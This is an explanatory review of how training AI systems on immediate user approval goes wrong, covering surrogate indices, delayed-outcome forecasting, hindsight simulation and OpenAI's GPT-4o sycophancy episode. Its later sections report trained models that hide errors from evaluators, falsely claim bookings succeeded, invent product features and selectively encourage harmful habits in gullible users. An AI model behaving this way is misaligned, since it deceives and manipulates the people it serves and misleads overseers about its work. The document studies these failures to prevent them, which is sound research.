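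Li and colleagues also found that simulated feedback was much easier to use than real feedback. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant to the answer, identified a problem and was specific enough to act on. Feedback met all three criteria in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% with real ones. Matching the kinds of tasks barely changed the gap. Methods like FACA, which have been tested only with simulated users, may therefore work less well with real ones.

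### When customers are thankful for a failure

Misreading a few replies can do lasting damage if a system keeps training on its own conversations. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small models that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. The study covered 127 simulated "lives" of six days to a year. In most of them, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped for a simulated user in WebShop. Its score rose from about 13 out of 100 to about 62 when the judge knew the true result.

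In one experiment, a second small model judged a shopping model's attempts by reading the user's reaction. It sometimes mistook polite disappointment for approval. One user received nothing, thanked the shopping model warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave this the top score. Three of the five shopping models learned from such failures on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, because the models had mostly stopped buying anything.

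A revised judge first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of five shopping models then stayed close to the best possible score for two weeks. But clear approval was rare, so they learned from only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. The cause is unknown. Kongsilp suggests testing whether a judge given the true result would do better with equally few attempts to learn from.

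The revised judge failed for a different reason on τ²-bench. Customers there can't see the database, so they sincerely thanked the agent for bookings it had got wrong. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days of nightly training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. Some of that drop came from the training itself, since models that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%. All the users were simulated, and larger models may be less fragile.

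FACA has some protection against this because it checks the database at the end. In the earlier example, a turn that was followed by a confirmation still got −0.41 when the attempt failed. But FACA has no protection when all eight attempts in a group fail, which happened in 28% of the smaller model's groups. In those groups, a satisfied reply to a wrong booking could have made the same mistake more likely.

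Kongsilp proposes learning from what customers do as well as what they write. A returned product or a cancelled booking can reveal a failure that the customer couldn't see during the conversation. These signals may arrive days or weeks later, though, and the system again has to work out which turn caused the failure.

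## What goes wrong when approval stands in for lasting benefit?

Thanks, star ratings and thumbs-up clicks are attractive training signals because they arrive immediately and are easy to collect, while returns and cancellations arrive late. As with any score, more conversations average out random errors in approval, but they don't correct a consistent preference for the wrong replies and can even make the wrong choice more certain.

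Suppose a tutor's pupils rate each lesson as soon as it ends and sit an exam some weeks later. When a pupil gets stuck, the tutor can either give the answer or make the pupil try again. Trying again raises the average exam mark by 6 points out of 100, but it annoys pupils and so lowers the average rating by 0.3 points out of 5. The standard deviation is 20 for individual marks and 1 for individual ratings, so the difference between the two methods is 0.3 standard deviations on both measures. The table shows how often the tutor would choose the method that teaches more by adopting whichever has the higher average mark or rating.

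| Pupils taught by each method | Right choice from exam marks | Right choice from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 25% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

A tutor who relies on ratings picks the better method by luck a quarter of the time with ten pupils per method, and hardly ever with a thousand. A reward model trained on the ratings would also score the worse method higher, and the policy would learn to give answers away.

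### When can an early measure replace a late one?

Medical researchers often use early measures, such as tumor size, because they can't wait to see how long patients live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows when such substitutes give the right answer and how to combine several of them into one.

Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment in which the tutor assigns the methods at random and records early measures S, such as ratings, but doesn't yet have the exam marks Y. The other is a set of records of earlier pupils that contains both S and Y. From these records, a researcher estimates the surrogate index, which is the average exam mark of pupils with given early measures:

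index(s) = E[Y | S = s]

A method's estimated effect is then the difference in average index between the pupils who got it and those who didn't. In a linear model, this equals the sum of the method's effects on the early measures, each multiplied by that measure's coefficient.

The estimate depends on random assignment, or something equivalent to it, and on two other conditions. First, early measures must predict exam marks in the same way in both sets of data. Second, among pupils with the same early measures and background, knowing which method the tutor used must not help predict the exam mark. This condition, called surrogacy, requires that the method affect the exam mark only through the early measures.

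Ratings alone fail this condition. Suppose that in past records each extra rating point went with 5 more exam marks, because pupils who understood a lesson tended to like it. Suppose also that giving pupils the answer raises the rating by 0.3 points but lowers their exam results by 6 marks. The index would then predict a gain of 1.5 marks. If two pupils both rate a lesson 4, the one who worked out the answer will probably do better in the exam than the one who was given it.

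Suppose the tutor also sets a ten-question quiz a few days after the lesson. With both measures, the model's prediction is close to the truth.

| Early measure | Effect of giving the answer | Exam marks per point | Predicted effect on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.3 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Quiz score | −2 | 3 | −6.0 |
| Both | | | −5.7 |

Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measures because a single one can give misleading predictions. In one of their examples, people who click on informative advertisements often go on to buy the product. A model trained on past data from these ads would overrate clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. The error would be smaller if the model also used the time people spend on the seller's website.

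*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even when the method affects the later outcome only through the early measures. Keen pupils may give higher ratings and also study harder. Past records would then link ratings to exam marks even if making a lesson more enjoyable did not help anyone learn. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early measure and harms the later outcome.

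Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job training program for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set these long-term results aside and tried to predict them from Riverside's early results, using an index built from data on three other places.

| Data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index's prediction for nine years |
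|---|---|---|
| First three months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First year and a half | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index was nearly right, while the average effect so far was almost twice the true figure because the early gains later faded. With three months of data, the index was far too low. A direct check against the long-term results also showed that surrogacy failed with nine months of data or less. Athey and colleagues prove that no one can detect such a failure from the two sets of data alone, so somebody has to wait for the real outcome at least once.

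An index can also serve as a reward. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to train a policy to choose which customers to target, then checked it against 18 months of actual revenue. The policy did better than the company's existing practice, whereas training directly on the first one to six months of revenue brought no detectable improvement.

### Learning while the result is still coming in

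Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be playing two months later. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) measures this by counting the days on which a person listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. If the system waited for that count, it would have no measurements for a new show during its first two months.

Their method updates its forecast as the days pass. It learns from older shows how listening on one day relates to listening on others, and combines this with what people have done so far with the new show. It also tracks how uncertain the forecast still is. Actual listening gradually replaces the predicted part, so an error in the early forecast doesn't last.

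The researchers first ran simulations with records of 200 shows. An algorithm that learned only from whether people came back the next day kept making poor recommendations however long it ran, even though returning the next day seems like a sensible sign of habit. The forecasting method did almost as well as a hypothetical one with access to all 60 days at once.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test, which randomly assigned hundreds of millions of users to different versions of the system. Both versions ranked shows by the chance that a person would try them, multiplied by the expected number of listening days. The old version estimated those days only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, while the new one also used the incomplete records of more recent listeners. For recently released shows, the new version increased listening days per recommendation by more than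 50%. Across all shows it increased them by 7%, but people tried slightly fewer new shows, so a company that looked only at that number would have kept the old version.

A customer service company could similarly forecast whether a customer will need to get in touch again within a month. It could then score each conversation sooner, though it would still have to divide that score among the turns. The choice of what to forecast also matters, because even a good forecast may not measure benefit. Sixty days of listening is a better measure than one click, but it still measures use, and people can use something a lot without benefiting from it.

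### When evaluators see only part of what happened

The tutor's pupils see the whole lesson and lack only the exam result. People who judge an AI system often also miss part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches a system in this case.

In one model, an episode has a true return G, but the evaluator sees only some of what happened. The evaluator averages the returns of all the episodes that could have looked that way, weighted by how likely each one seems. This average is the apparent return, G_obs. Training on the evaluator's preferences raises the average apparent return instead of the average true return.

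The evaluator overestimates an episode when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behavior, each relative to another policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* increases the average overestimate and makes the policy look better.
- *Overjustification* reduces the average underestimate but makes the policy's true return worse. The system spends too much on proving that it did well.

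They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the one that looks best must show at least one of these behaviors relative to the truly best one. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and it is short. For any policy,

average apparent return − average true return = average overestimate − average underestimate

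The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the policy that is actually best, so the gap between its apparent and true returns is larger. That gap equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the policy that looks best must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate. A larger overestimate with a higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate with a lower true return is called overjustification.

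In their simplest example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second program. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off, but then a failure subtracts 6 because the user dislikes hidden failures. The evaluator sees only the log. If the second program doesn't appear there, the assistant may have stopped after the driver, or it may have tried the second installation, failed and hidden the error. Suppose the installation works half the time and the evaluator considers these two explanations equally likely.

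| After installing the driver | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Try, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training would teach the assistant to hide its errors. Showing errors would look better only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a log with no errors meant a hidden failure.

But a suspicious evaluator can also teach the assistant the wrong behavior. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is now the best choice, with a true return of 1, but the evaluator estimates its return at −4.4. The evaluator correctly estimates the return of an open attempt at −2.5, which makes it look like the best option. The assistant would learn to make an attempt that will probably fail, because stopping looks like hiding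 a failure.

If designers know how evaluators interpret what they see, they can correct for it. In four small tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. But designers rarely know those beliefs, and the feedback may lack some of the information they need. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether error messages were on or off, so even unlimited feedback can't show how much the evaluator would mind having them off.

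The situation in these toy problems is common. The simulated airline customers who thanked an agent for a wrong booking couldn't see the database either, so an agent that learns from their thanks has no incentive to mention its mistakes.

### Learning which users to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. In each round, the model held new conversations and the users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made the approved replies more likely and the others less likely. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training.

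| Setting | What users approved of | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

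The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues changed the setting about personal problems to have only 2% of users reward such replies. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

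Suppose approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, and 2% of users approve of harmful encouragement and disapprove of good advice, while the other 98% do the reverse. If the model had to treat everyone alike, it would learn to give good advice, which averages 0.96, rather than harmful encouragement, which averages −0.96. But a model that can tell the users apart can average 1 by giving each group what it likes. The overall gain is only 0.04, but in a conversation with a susceptible user, encouragement scores 2 points more than good advice. Credit depends on the situation, so ratings from other users don't correct the mistake. A model learns harmless personalization the same way, such as giving short answers to people who prefer them.

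The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Drawing up to 75% of the training data from standard safety datasets did little to stop the behavior. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to talk customers out of the trip, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. Adding the safety data improved some of those scores while the model went on encouraging harmful habits.

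Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harm, so the experiments don't show how many real people would do so. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. The descriptions of susceptible users also hinted that they were gullible, which made them easy to recognize, but the researchers report that the effect persisted without the hint.

Most of these conversations had one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this training was too unstable to produce much more harm. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves. Every method for assigning credit more accurately has this drawback when the final score is approval, because it helps the system find the early turns that win approval, including the manipulative ones.

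### Asking for a verdict after the consequences

If people approve too soon, one remedy is to ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, do this with simulated consequences. In their main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, while the customer has to ask. The customer then buys one of them or nothing, and the outcome gets a score for true benefit:

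- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for a product that lacks what the customer needs
- for a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three televisions on offer has it. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing and the score is 0. If it claims that one of them has 8K, the customer may buy it and leave delighted, but the score is −1.

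Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons between conversations. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and judged which conversation was better. In one version, it judged as soon as the conversation ended. In the other, which the researchers call hindsight simulation, it first learned how the purchase had turned out, for example whether the television really had 8K resolution.

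Training on immediate judgments steadily raised satisfaction but pushed true benefit below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Training on judgments made with hindsight raised both satisfaction and true benefit, which ended above zero. Restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses gave similar results. The chatbots trained on shopping with hindsight also became more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of general questions, while those trained on immediate judgments became less truthful. In a study with real people, hindsight training improved both the benefit people got and their satisfaction.

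Simulating the outcome works because the result doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. For example, what the chatbot tells a customer doesn't change whether a television has 8K. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors are unrelated to what the chatbot wrote.

That condition is much harder to meet when the conversation itself produces the benefit. A pupil's exam mark depends on what the tutor said, so a simulation has to predict how each explanation will affect the pupil's memory weeks later. If it wrongly predicts that pupils will remember clear answers, it will reward the tutor for giving answers away, just as the ratings did. A language model acting as judge can also overrate a trained system, as GPT-4o apparently did with Sotopia-RL's agents. Hindsight therefore suits purchases and bookings better than teaching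 or emotional support.

### Approval in released products

Researchers at Meta have trained a chatbot on approval from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a Love Reaction, an emoji users can add. Few replies get one, but Love Reactions correlated with users returning over the long term. Across ten past updates of the chatbot, the predicted and actual rates of Love Reactions had a correlation of 0.95.

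That correlation shows that the reward model predicts Love Reactions well, not that replies with more of them are better for people. The link with returning users is better evidence, but happy users may both return more and give more Love Reactions, in which case earning more reactions wouldn't bring anyone back. The paper warns that the reward model mainly measures positive tone and would give it too much weight if used alone. A system that learns to earn Love Reactions through warmth alone is hacking the reward. The paper recommends separate checks on helpfulness, facts, instruction following and safety.

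OpenAI had more serious trouble in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term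 feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But that test measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model trained to win approval was likely to pass. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model based on the favorable results.

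Afterwards, the company promised to add such tests and to let behavior problems block a release even when the numbers look good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it considers often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, disagreed and said that including any thumbs-up data is risky. Both views fit the evidence if complaints are more reliable than praise, since people who complain have usually noticed a specific fault and people who approve may have missed one.

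### When is approval good enough?

Approval is a good guide when people can check the result before they give it. Someone who asked for a shorter email can see that it is shorter, and a telecom customer who has just changed a phone setting knows whether the phone now works. In these cases, approval is probably better than a judge's opinion, because the person knows what they wanted. Approval is a poor guide to whether a medical claim is true or a contract will hold up in court.

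However, people sometimes approve of a reply that doesn't benefit them even when they can see all of it. The simulated users who liked hearing their political views confirmed, for example, had read the whole reply. Hindsight helps people who would later regret their approval, but some people never find out that the advice was bad, or keep liking it anyway.

Evidence from online companies suggests that early measures usually show correctly whether a change is good or bad in the long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that a change with a good early effect rarely has a bad long-term effect. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

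The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see. Sigerson and colleagues describe several.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality signals, such as those against clickbait | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less viewing after three weeks | More viewing after three months |
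| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time on the site | More time after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort spent on refining searches | Fewer return visits |

A flattering chatbot is more like clickbait than like an ordinary change to a website, so these cases may be a better guide to it than the 95% figure. The evidence for general agreement is also incomplete, because companies tend to end clearly bad experiments early and so know less about how those would have turned out. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

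Training on an early measure is also riskier than using it to judge a finished product. One participant gave the example of a company that finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, activity on day 7 will rise but will no longer predict much about activity on day 60. A training algorithm searches for such shortcuts automatically and can try far more of them than a product team can.

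The experts' main advice was to run at least a few long experiments, because only these can show whether an early measure works. They don't have to be large. By the same formula as for success rates, the tutor would need about 175 pupils per method to detect the 6-mark difference in the exam. The tutor would have to wait a few weeks for the marks, but could then check whether the ratings or the quiz had predicted them.
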